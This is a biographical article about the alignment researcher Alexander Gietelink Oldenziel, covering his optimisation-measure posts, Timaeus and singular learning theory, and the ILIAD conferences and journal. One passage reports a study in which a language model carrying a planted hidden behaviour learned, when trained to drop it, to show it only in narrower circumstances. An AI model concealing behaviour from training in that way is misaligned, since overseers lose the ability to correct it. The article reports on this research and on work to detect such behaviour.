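# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel: from mathematics to building the field of theoretical AI alignment

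## How did Gietelink Oldenziel move from mathematics to AI alignment?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a Dutch mathematician by training who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He co-founded the research nonprofit Timaeus in 2023, and as of August 2026 he was executive director of Iliad, a nonprofit that runs conferences, courses and fellowships on the mathematics of alignment.

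The problem exists because developers train a modern AI system, a large neural network, until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. They then have to work out from the outside what goals it has learned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

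Gietelink Oldenziel entered AI alignment through agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents, goals and optimisation are, meant to support alignment. Much of this research developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and on the web forum LessWrong. A good deal of his later work is field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of the researchers on a problem through events, courses, funding, journals and new organisations.

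### Training and first comments

Little about his education is public. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, its founders introduced him as a DPhil (doctoral) student at University College London "with a background in mathematics", responsible for strategy and outreach. Neither that announcement nor his LessWrong profile gives his earlier degrees, doctoral subject or supervisor, and it is unclear whether he finished the doctorate. Both also omit his role, and its dates, at PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety and later ran a joint residency with Iliad.

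His own writing is a better guide to how he became interested in AI alignment. On his profile, Gietelink Oldenziel calls himself a "true-born Dutchman" and endorses Crocker's rules, which invite others to be as blunt with him as they like. For most of his output, he directs readers to two running pages of short posts, one of which, *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform*, dates from November 2022.

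In some early comments, undated in the collection *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*, he described himself as "strongly on the Agent Foundations train". He was already puzzled that so little happened outside MIRI when everyone kept telling him that money was nearly limitless. He knew several people who wanted to contribute but felt adrift, which he thought was a waste of talent. As an outsider, he guessed that MIRI's reasons were a somewhat anti-academic culture, a belief that it already had the smartest people, the time it would take to teach newcomers and a lack of organisational energy. He asked for someone from MIRI to answer.

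By 2023 he was both organising and doing theory. Between April and August he announced a workshop on singular learning theory (the mathematics that Timaeus would take up), ran a prize contest and co-wrote three posts on agent foundations.

### Measuring optimisation

Two of those posts are about a single question. Claude Shannon turned the vague idea of "information" into a quantity that one can measure in bits. Could someone do the same for "optimisation", the pushing of the world towards preferred outcomes? Gietelink Oldenziel had toyed with this before, in an early comment on how to measure the optimising power of evolution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* came out in May 2023 under the account of mattmacdermott, with Gietelink Oldenziel as co-author. The sequel followed in August, and a footnote there records a dispute between "Alexander" and "Matt" over whether to call the thing a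 measure or a yardstick. (Matt vetoed yardstick.)

They start from an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. It scores an outcome by taking the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good. If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the score is −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others, one weights each by its default probability, meaning how likely it would be if nobody acted. A score of 10 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was 1 in 1,024.

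Several commenters disliked that the measure depended on somebody's expectations. One complained that if you knew everything about an optimiser, nothing it did would surprise you, so it would stop counting as an optimiser. The reply was that surprise is measured against what would happen without the optimiser. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a tidying robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits, even if you understand exactly how the robot works. This answers the complaint as stated, but it leaves open where the default distribution should come from, which one commenter thought was the entire problem.

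MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel worried instead that Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. Intuitively, coming second out of three should count for more when second place is almost as good as first than when it is barely better than last. Capturing this requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average (the "expected utility"). But these numbers have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, does not change the preferences they describe, so it should not change a sensible measure of optimisation either.

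They first tried to fix this by counting utility upwards from the worst outcome. This removes the dependence on zero and unit, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome is imaginary and has no chance of happening. They also looked at a method from John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher. Their base-2 version turns the utility function u into a probability distribution q, with q(x) proportional to 2 to the power u(x). Then log₂ q(x) is u(x) minus a constant, so choosing the action whose results take the fewest bits on average to encode, using a code built for q, is the same as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. But the bits are only a restatement of utility, so doubling every utility also doubles the difference in bits between any two outcomes.

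In August, in *Optimisation Measures*, they wrote down what they wanted from a measure that compares an achieved distribution of outcomes with the default one:

1. Continuity: small changes in the inputs make small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.
4. If expected utility is the same as under the default, the score is zero.
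5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: the score of a probabilistic mixture of two results is the same mixture of their scores.
7. The measure should be "interesting and not weird".

They prove that a score meeting the first six conditions can be little more than expected utility. Convex-linearity means the score must be an average, over outcomes, of a number attached to each one. The fifth condition requires that average to rank results exactly as expected utility does, so by a standard uniqueness theorem the attached numbers are the original utilities, up to a shift and a rescaling. The fourth condition fixes the shift, leaving only the scale free, and the second and third require the scale to adjust when the utilities change units.

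One measure that passes all six conditions divides the gain in expected utility over the default by the utility gap between two fixed reference outcomes. If the reference outcomes are worth 0 and 10, and an action raises expected utility from 4 to 9, the score is 0.5, and doubling all the utilities doesn't change it. This measure is boring and fails the seventh condition. The result isn't an impossibility theorem, because the seventh condition is informal and a cleverer choice of scale might still yield something new. The two of them called it "moderately strong evidence", which seems about right.

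Since the requirements could not all be met, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping convex-linearity. He defined the amount of optimisation as the smallest change to the default distribution that would have produced a result at least as good. The change is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Knocking over furniture while tidying a room does not raise the score, because a less disruptive way of tidying would have produced an equally good result. If an action makes the single best outcome certain, and that outcome had a default chance of 1 in 1,024, the score is again 10 bits. The drawback is that single outcomes no longer have scores that average to the overall score, so half of the analogy with Shannon no longer holds.

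A commenter asked why earning more money from a menial job should count as more optimisation than pulling off an armed robbery for less, when the robbery is harder. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimisation. That is a choice about what the word should mean, which can't be derived from the mathematics. The two authors also wrote that utility functions might already be the right formalisation, that the right one might have nothing to do with utility, or that the information analogy might have led them to put form over substance. They had no plans to continue the work.

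### How a utility maximiser might form

The post in between, *Crystal Healing* (June 2023, also co-written), turns from how much an agent optimises to where such agents come from. Agent foundations had mostly studied ideal agents. The central result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real agents often have no such settled preference. For example, a boy who grows up in Manchester supports United and would refuse to switch to Liverpool, but if he had grown up in Liverpool, he would refuse to switch to United.

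Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps like that in its preferences can still avoid sure losses. As he recounts in *Why Not Subagents?*, one can view such an agent as a committee of utility maximisers, each of which can veto any change from the status quo. *Crystal Healing* accepts this but points out that the committee passes up sure gains. Suppose one member prefers A and the other prefers B. The agent has A and is offered B plus a dollar for it, and afterwards A plus a dollar for B. Taking both trades would leave the agent with A and two extra dollars, but each member vetoes the swap that hurts it.

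The same thing happens when the committee will face only one of the offers and does not know which. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent has A and is offered B plus a dollar, or has B and is offered A plus a dollar. If both members veto, the agent ends up with A or B at even odds. If neither does, the odds are the same and it has an extra dollar. The members are in a prisoner's dilemma, with the veto as defection. They can escape it if they play repeatedly without a fixed end, if they can bind themselves, if they are copies of each other, or if they can read each other's source code and prove that the other will cooperate. A committee that learns to cooperate has filled in its missing preferences. The classic "money pump" arguments then apply to it. Anyone can keep taking money from an agent with circular preferences by leading it through a series of trades, so the committee is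 under pressure to be consistent as well. The result is something close to a utility maximiser.

The best objection in the comments is that although you can model any agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto, it doesn't follow that the agent behaves like one in every respect. An agent may have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or computing time, and nothing stops that agent from making both trades and gaining the two dollars. One defender replied that the committee was only meant to describe behaviour. That largely concedes the objection, because a description chosen for convenience can't establish that an agent will forgo the money. This leaves a narrower claim about agents that really do stick to the status quo whenever some part of them objects.

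Another commenter disputed that filling the gaps is an improvement. A parent would refuse a small payment to rewind time and have different, equally lovable children, and the commenter thought we should fight any pressure to become the sort of agent that accepts. In an older dispute, *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies (ones that some alternative beats or equals in every case). *Crystal Healing* needs only a weaker claim, because it is about what selection tends to produce, not what rationality requires.

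### The brain efficiency prize

In April 2023, shortly before the first of these posts, Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for help checking a physics argument he could not assess himself. Jacob Cannell had argued on LessWrong that the human brain is close to the physical limits for a practical 10-watt computer, and that computer chips are approaching the same limits. If so, an AI would have less room to improve through better hardware, which Cannell thought weakened Yudkowsky's case for a sudden intelligence explosion. Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed, and puzzled that hardly anyone had checked the physics.

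He set out the terms in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The prize covered only the technical claims, not arguments about AI doom. As judge, he would reward whoever deepened the debate rather than decide who was right. This was sensible because he admitted he couldn't assess the analysis, but it meant that winning the prize couldn't show that an answer was correct.

Gietelink Oldenziel spent a fair amount of effort persuading people to take part. One commenter doubted Cannell's figures for energy lost in wiring but saw no reason to spend time on them, since a machine drawing a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less to run than the minimum wage. The commenter agreed to take part after Gietelink Oldenziel promised to split the money among all serious entries. When a specialist in nanoelectronics withdrew, calling Cannell's view a crackpot theory, he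 asked whether anything would make them comfortable continuing and pointed out that entrants could win without convincing Cannell.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced the results in July. The contest had drawn more than 100 technical comments. Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and two pseudonymous entrants, DaemonicSigil and spxtr, each received $150, paid by Cannell, Eli Tyre and Gietelink Oldenziel.

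The sharpest dispute was about wires. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. Cannell pictured a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each copying a bit to the next and using at least that much energy every time. Byrnes answered that on a wire of chip-like length the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same moment, so no bit is copied from tile to tile and the minimum doesn't apply. Erdil proposed testing the bound on a real cable, and spxtr did the calculation. When a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz travels down 100 metres of a particular coaxial cable, 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it loses roughly 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's claimed lower bound of about 10. Wires inside real chips do lose about 10 or more, but spxtr attributed this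 to engineering constraints.

Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it. He now said he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still accepted many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs in brains and chips. A commenter on the *Award Ceremony* post thought the problem was more basic than wires. A chip's operations per second measure exactly what arithmetic it can do, but a count of synaptic events doesn't correspond to any particular task that can be measured from outside. Comparing the two may therefore not mean much, even if every figure is correct.

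## What did he help to build at Timaeus, and what became of it?

### The Berkeley workshop

While the brain efficiency contest was running, Gietelink Oldenziel was also helping to organise the workshop that led to Timaeus. The workshop was about singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, had sketched a plan for using SLT in alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel published an interview with Murfet in February 2023. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists it among explanatory posts by Jesse Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics. In a later grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, the group credited Murfet with the research idea, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first explaining to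 alignment researchers why SLT might matter to them.

The organisers announced the workshop on 1 April 2023 in *Singularities against the Singularity*. The first week, in June, was online, with lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT for anyone with a technical undergraduate degree. The second was in person at a Berkeley inn, with research talks and a weekend hackathon, and Gietelink Oldenziel was one of the advertised speakers. According to the Manifund proposal, roughly 140 people attended online and 40 in person. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding how a network builds up its knowledge would not solve alignment by itself, but that serious progress would probably need breakthroughs there.

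On 12 July, ten days after the workshop ended, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) turned the workshop's ideas into a research agenda. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote it with Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, another physics graduate from Amsterdam. Developmental interpretability uses SLT to guide the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following it from the embryo.

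### Why training might happen in stages

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. SLT studies the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A low λ means that a large volume of settings has close to the minimum loss.

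Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and ε is 0.0001. If the loss is x² + y², λ is 1 and the good settings form a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is x²y², with x and y both running from −1 to 1, λ is 1/2, with an extra logarithmic factor. The good settings then form a cross along the two axes, with an area of 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.22, some 700 times larger than the disc. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the cross's area only about sevenfold.

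The cross is the more realistic picture of a neural network. If x and y are the strengths of two connections in a row and the right output is zero, switching off either connection makes the other irrelevant. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same measure around one particular trained setting and is used to gauge how complex the model is there.

The link to stages comes from Watanabe's free energy formula. Given n training examples, a Bayesian learner (one that spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates on the data) favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately n × loss + λ × ln n. For example, a simple solution might have loss 0.31 and λ = 10, and a complicated one loss 0.30 and λ = 15. At 1,000 examples the totals are about 379 and 404, so the learner favours the simple solution. By 10,000 they are about 3,192 and 3,138, and it favours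 the complicated one. The switch comes at around 4,200 examples. Because belief depends exponentially on these totals, nearly all of it moves to the complicated solution over a fairly short interval, in a phase transition like water freezing.

Real networks are instead usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single parameter setting to reduce the loss. Hoogland and colleagues admitted that a single training run resembles one particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They still conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training were phase transitions in SLT's sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both.

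If that was right, researchers could watch for the moment when a dangerous ability or a habit of deception formed, then intervene or stop training. Wentworth thought the post understated the importance of this. He argued in a comment that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for people to see where it is heading, so the transitions are where safety problems surprise them.

They also listed ways the idea could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort through them. Each transition might involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret the whole network again each time. Or the structures might form separately, with no way to combine them into an account of the finished model. They gave themselves six months to find out whether the idea "has legs".

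### Starting the organisation

The four began planning Timaeus in June and announced it on 22 October 2023. Hoogland was executive director, van Wingerden handled operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel was responsible for strategy and outreach. Murfet set the research agenda while keeping his post in Melbourne. One version of the announcement leaves him out of the core team, while the version Timaeus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists him as research director. According to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

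Timaeus's first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, led by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Timaeus planned to spend part of its time bringing established scientists into alignment, because the field was short of senior people who could mentor others. It acknowledged that a better theory of learning might also speed up AI capabilities, and Murfet said in the comments that they would decide project by project what to publish.

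In September there was a four-day workshop at the University of Amsterdam, where Gietelink Oldenziel gave the introductory talk on Bayesian statistics and learning theory. A two-day hackathon in Melbourne followed in October. In November Timaeus held a seven-day conference in Oxford, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and then two more days to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems. The posts he lists on his profile include the August calls for research assistants and for applications to the Oxford conference. All this fits his title, but it's hard to tell from the public record which parts he organised and which Hoogland or van Wingerden did.

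### Early results

Researchers needed a way to estimate the LLC before they could use it on real networks. The method starts from a trained network and takes many noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the parameters close to where they began, then measures how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby parameter settings have nearly the same loss, the average rise is small and the estimate is low.

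In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus said that these estimates were accurate in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, a simplified kind of network for which theory gives the exact answer. In a toy model of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, changes in the LLC marked the transitions. A language model with 3 million parameters, very small even for the time, learned in distinct stages, some of which did not show up in the loss.

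These stages were not always fast when measured in training steps, though. Timaeus therefore began calling them "developmental stages", and later wrote in a funding application that larger models don't go through the same sharp transitions as small ones. This adjustment was reasonable given the evidence, but it weakens Wentworth's argument, which depended on sudden changes. The claim that the LLC can reveal a change that isn't visible in the loss still stands.

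Gietelink Oldenziel did not co-author any of the four papers behind these results. Hoogland, two Timaeus research assistants, Murfet's group in Melbourne and several independent researchers wrote them, and the first two papers were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched. He also did not co-author a later paper by Wang, Hoogland and colleagues. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) measured the LLC separately for individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and tracked the heads as they took on different jobs, such as matching brackets.

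### Doubts about the theory

An early commenter on the Timaeus announcement asked whether anyone had established phase transitions outside toy networks. An S-shaped loss curve looks like a transition, but it can have other causes. Murfet answered that people used the term for two things. A Bayesian phase transition is a sudden shift of belief as the number of examples grows. A dynamical one happens when SGD lingers near one critical point of the loss and then near another. He argued that, with enough data, a Bayesian transition underlies a drop in loss if the LLC is higher at the second point than at the first, which researchers can check by estimating both. He conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy models, though he was reasonably confident they existed.

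Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic criticism that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on data they have not seen. Timaeus pointed its readers to his post and the long discussion underneath.

In singular learning theory (SLT), a Bayesian learner with plenty of data has an average excess error on new examples of about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*, the page for the Amsterdam workshop, therefore describes the learning coefficient as a measure of effective dimension. A network with a million parameters can behave like a much smaller model if its λ is low. But λ depends on how the network's parameters translate into behaviour. One could design a network in which useless functions take up most of the parameter space, and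 SLT would apply to it just as well. The theory alone therefore does not explain why the networks people actually use give so much of that space to useful functions.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on her own mathematical theory of alignment, identified a similar gap in a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. She thought SLT was missing two pieces: a link between ideal Bayesian learning and a practical method such as SGD, and an account of what is special about neural network architectures. If SLT had both, she wrote, it would simply be the theory for understanding deep learning. She also thought the agenda should centre on generalisation rather than phase transitions. Even so, she called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. The dispute is partly about whether to judge SLT by what it explains now or by what it might explain once somebody fills the gaps.

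Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, was impressed by how well the team worked but had some background scepticism. He had seen other elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, turn out to explain rather little. He had not evaluated the research in depth and asked people not to defer to him on it.

### The position paper and the search for safety uses

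Gietelink Oldenziel did co-author *You Are What You Eat*, a Timaeus position paper from February 2025 whose first author is the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur. Two networks can do equally well on their training data yet compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Testing alone may not reveal which one you have. The paper argues that alignment therefore requires understanding how training data shapes what goes on inside a model.

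Timaeus summarised the proposed route in its update for 2024. The data and architecture determine the loss landscape, which together with the training method determines the path of learning. That path determines which internal algorithms the model ends up with. Developers already try to align models by choosing data, such as examples of good behaviour or people's preferences between answers. A theory of these links might let them predict what a given choice of data will produce.

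The best illustration comes from an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, again without Gietelink Oldenziel. They trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. With few different tasks in the training data, the models memorised them, and with many, they learned a general method. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorising. The free energy formula explains this switch. The general method was simpler but less accurate on the training tasks, so the more complicated solution replaced it once the gain in accuracy outweighed the added complexity. This is a bit worrying for alignment, because a model can learn the behaviour you wanted and then lose it with further training, while its loss continues to improve.

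Work on deception also fed into the position paper. Hubinger and colleagues had planted a hidden bad behaviour in a language model and then tried to train it away, but the model instead learned to show it in narrower circumstances. They suggested that SGD tends towards simple changes, and that hiding a behaviour may be simpler than removing it. In a 2024 funding application, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus proposed to test this using the LLC. It also proposed a detector for hidden behaviours, a study of jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples, and an evaluation of how a model gets its answers.

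In the August 2026 closing report on that application, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, and that its priorities had also changed.

| Proposed project | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluation based on understanding | Not published in its planned form; some ideas went into a paper on compressing models |
| Detector for hidden behaviours | Not built by Timaeus; someone else succeeded with a closely related method |
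| Simplicity and deception | The conceptual part became *You Are What You Eat*; applied work continued in a 2026 paper on biases in reward models |
| Long-prompt jailbreaks | Not done; the team studied related questions instead |

Other funding more than made up the shortfall. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000, and by February 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and around $2.5 million for the year. It had also scaled its LLC estimates to models with billions of parameters, often using only a few hundred samples, which removed one of its main worries.

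In their 2023 Manifund proposal, the founders expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years, but progress was slower. Timaeus wrote in early 2025 that it had only recently become able to apply its work to safety at all, and the 2026 paper on reward models is the closest thing to a new alignment technique in Hoogland's report. The basic science went much better. Timaeus and its collaborators turned a quantity from pure mathematics into something people can measure in large language models, and showed that it reveals changes that don't show up in the loss, but they haven't shown that it makes a frontier model safer.

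### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. It planned to grow to between 40 and 80 staff in two years, raise an initial $100–150 million, and use AI heavily to automate the research. In the launch post, Resolution argued that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, and that small organisations would struggle to do so in the time left.

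The founders also acknowledged that SLT might identify the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but can't determine what behaviour to aim for. They hoped the target would come from scalable oversight, which uses methods such as debate between AIs to help people judge work they can't check unaided. Hoogland wrote that Timaeus had merged into the new organisation by August.

The founding team that Resolution listed included Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, but not Gietelink Oldenziel. He was still posting Timaeus's updates in February 2025, and by August 2026 he was running Iliad. Neither he nor Timaeus appears to have announced when or why his role there ended.

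## How did the ILIAD conferences grow into the organisation he now runs?

### Three conferences in Berkeley

Gietelink Oldenziel started the conference series while he was still at Timaeus. In June 2024 he and Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, announced ILIAD, a free conference on the mathematics of alignment. It ran from 28 August to 3 September at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and about 120 people attended.

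The 2023 workshop had covered a single theory, while ILIAD had five tracks. Hoogland led the one on SLT and Daniel Hermann the one on agent foundations. Paul Riechers ran a track on computational mechanics, James Crutchfield's theory of the minimal internal states needed to predict a process. Tom Everitt's track used models of cause and effect to study what agents have an incentive to do. Wentworth led "How It All Fits Together", whose theme was more or less the purpose of the event. One of the founders later wrote in a comment that they had started ILIAD because they felt research directions had much more in common than people assumed.

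Outside the tracks, ILIAD was an unconference, where anyone attending could propose and lead a session and people went to whatever interested them. The organisers thought this was the best way to "release the latent creative energies" of those present. It also suits a field whose researchers disagree about which approach is right, because nobody has to decide beforehand whose work deserves a slot. The organisers admitted that so much freedom can be scary, and promised plenty of organised sessions as well.

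| Event | Dates | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | Berkeley | About 120 |
| Agent Foundations 2025 | Spring 2025, five days | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | Not published |
| ODYSSEY | 25–29 August 2025 | Berkeley | More than 100 |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | 2–6 March 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | About 35 planned |
| AENEID | 3–7 August 2026 | Berkeley | 150–200 planned |

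ILIAD (2025) kept the unconference format for ODYSSEY and added scalable oversight and debate between AIs to the advertised topics. The figure for AENEID's size comes from ILIAD's April 2026 announcement, and the organisers do not seem to have published the actual turnout.

The Carnegie Mellon meetings were smaller and dealt only with agent foundations. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* listed topics such as decision theory and how an agent should reason with limited computing time. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced the 2026 meeting, the third in the series.

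The best evidence that these meetings helped anyone's research is *Research Reflections*, a 2025 essay by someone who had spent a decade in AI safety. The author was used to seeing collaborators drift apart as their tastes diverged. At Carnegie Mellon that spring, the author gave much the same talk as the year before, but this time a conversation with Scott Garrabrant led to a paper for ODYSSEY. Another ODYSSEY paper, Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*, suddenly made Wentworth's work on abstraction seem urgent to the author too.

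Wentworth studies when different minds that observe the same world will settle on the same concepts. He looks for variables that meet two conditions: once you know the variable, learning about one part of a system gives you almost no further information about the others, and you can work out the variable from any one of several parts. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box is roughly such a variable. You can measure it in any corner, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing about one corner by looking more closely at the opposite one. If people and AIs both end up with such variables, it should be easier to express what people want in terms that an AI shares. Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some philosophical points, but the essay's author thought *Condensation* was a leap forward for the mathematics.

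This is one person's impression, and the author warned that others might not share it, although a commenter had noticed something similar. The researchers in the story had mostly known each other's work for years. The story suggests that the meetings help people already in the field understand each other, but it is little evidence of whether they bring in anyone new.

### Paying people to review papers

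Papers like these had no obvious venue. Much early alignment research appeared on LessWrong and its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum, while machine learning conferences favour work that researchers can test on current models. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore ran a small conference journal with Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) write in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that some academics thought alignment research was sloppy, prone to hubris and repeated existing work. Some alignment researchers, in turn, thought academia was slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The two editors saw "substantial truth" in many of these criticisms and wanted a venue that combined the careful reading of a good journal with the speed of a forum.

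The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, a length of time they called silly. They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but enough did.

For the ODYSSEY issue they aimed to finish reviews within two months and offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether positive or negative. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", to appear beside the authors' own. Journals usually keep reviews private, so readers don't learn what the experts thought of a paper. The reviewer abstract is meant to contain what readers would most want to know before starting the paper, including its weaknesses and who is likely to find it worth reading.

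The organisers had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over these abstracts, but there were very few. Each paper cost about $850, which covered two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered follow-up questions slowly. The prompt reports don't show that paying reviewers works, because the conference deadline may explain them, and when the organisers described the experiment they had neither made the payments nor asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

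### The alignment journal

In March 2026 this became a plan for a permanent journal. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel took responsibility for its content and execution and said a board of respected researchers would gradually take over editorial authority. Iliad incubates the journal, and Gietelink Oldenziel's profile lists the announcement among his posts. He seems to be a backer rather than an editor.

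The Alignment journal intends to pay reviewers far more than the Proceedings did. One tentative scheme offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 extra for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors think an average of about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, given that the research behind a typical US paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. The risks they list are that editors might favour people they know, that outsiders might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, and that some government employees can't accept payment.

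One commenter on the journal's announcement said that it read as if the editors had written it for LessWrong and that ordinary academics might not feel it was meant for them. The reply was that this was "just how we tend to talk", with a promise to be more conventional. Another commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take very speculative work. The editors were still discussing it.

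They had funding for the first year and expected to start taking submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and to publish each paper when it was ready. Whether the journal has published anything yet is unclear from the public record.

### From events to a nonprofit

The nonprofit Iliad started in May 2025, between the first two conferences. A September 2025 draft of its website described The Iliad Project as a scientific nonprofit for alignment theory research that ran the ILIAD series and other events. By August 2026, Iliad had 15 to 20 full-time staff in operations and research, with Gietelink Oldenziel as executive director. That appears to be the latest public statement of his title, so it is unconfirmed whether he still held the post in December, though nothing suggests that he had left.

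The organisation's first training programme was a joint residency with PIBBSS in London, from 5 January to 13 February 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, researchers would receive $6,000 to $15,000 for six weeks of work with a mentor. The call was mainly for people with a doctorate or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and listed 35 possible topics, from voting theory to the geometry of neural networks. Each resident was to write a research proposal, which Iliad would help them use to get 6 to 24 months of outside funding.

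Iliad then split the residency into a taught course called the Intensive and a research programme called the Fellowship, in which each fellow spends about three months on a project with a mentor. PIBBSS, by then renamed Principles of Intelligence, helped run the first Fellowship in the summer of 2026 and advertised for someone to manage it. For the autumn cohort in London, which was due to finish on 4 December, Iliad offered $6,000 a month for travel and housing.

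In April 2026, Iliad also hoped to incubate new research organisations similar to Timaeus and to Simplex, which applies computational mechanics to AI. By June, it wrote that it was incubating research organisations as well as the journal, but it did not name the organisations. It also had its own research team and was hiring engineers to automate research.

It is unclear who funds Iliad, because its announcements and job advertisements do not say. The residency call mentioned the UK AI Security Institute and three philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy, but only as places where residents could apply for money.

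### What the Intensive teaches

The Intensive usually lasts four weeks, with lectures, reading, discussion, exercises and programming from ten to six on weekdays. Iliad compares it to ARENA, a course in the engineering side of alignment research, but says the Intensive has more mathematics and less coding. Students get a $5,000 allowance. The first cohort, in April 2026, had 16 people, followed by about 15 in June and 37 in August. Iliad planned the August course in Berkeley as a three-week version, starting a week after AENEID, and scheduled monthly courses from September to November.

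The 20 or so modules cover alignment in general, learning theory, interpretability, agency, and safety guarantees and their limits. About 20 people contributed to the materials from the first course, which Iliad published in May. The Director of Education gave much of the credit to the network Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years, because it let Iliad ask specialists to write about their own subjects. Some of those subjects, such as SLT and computational mechanics, are also conference tracks.

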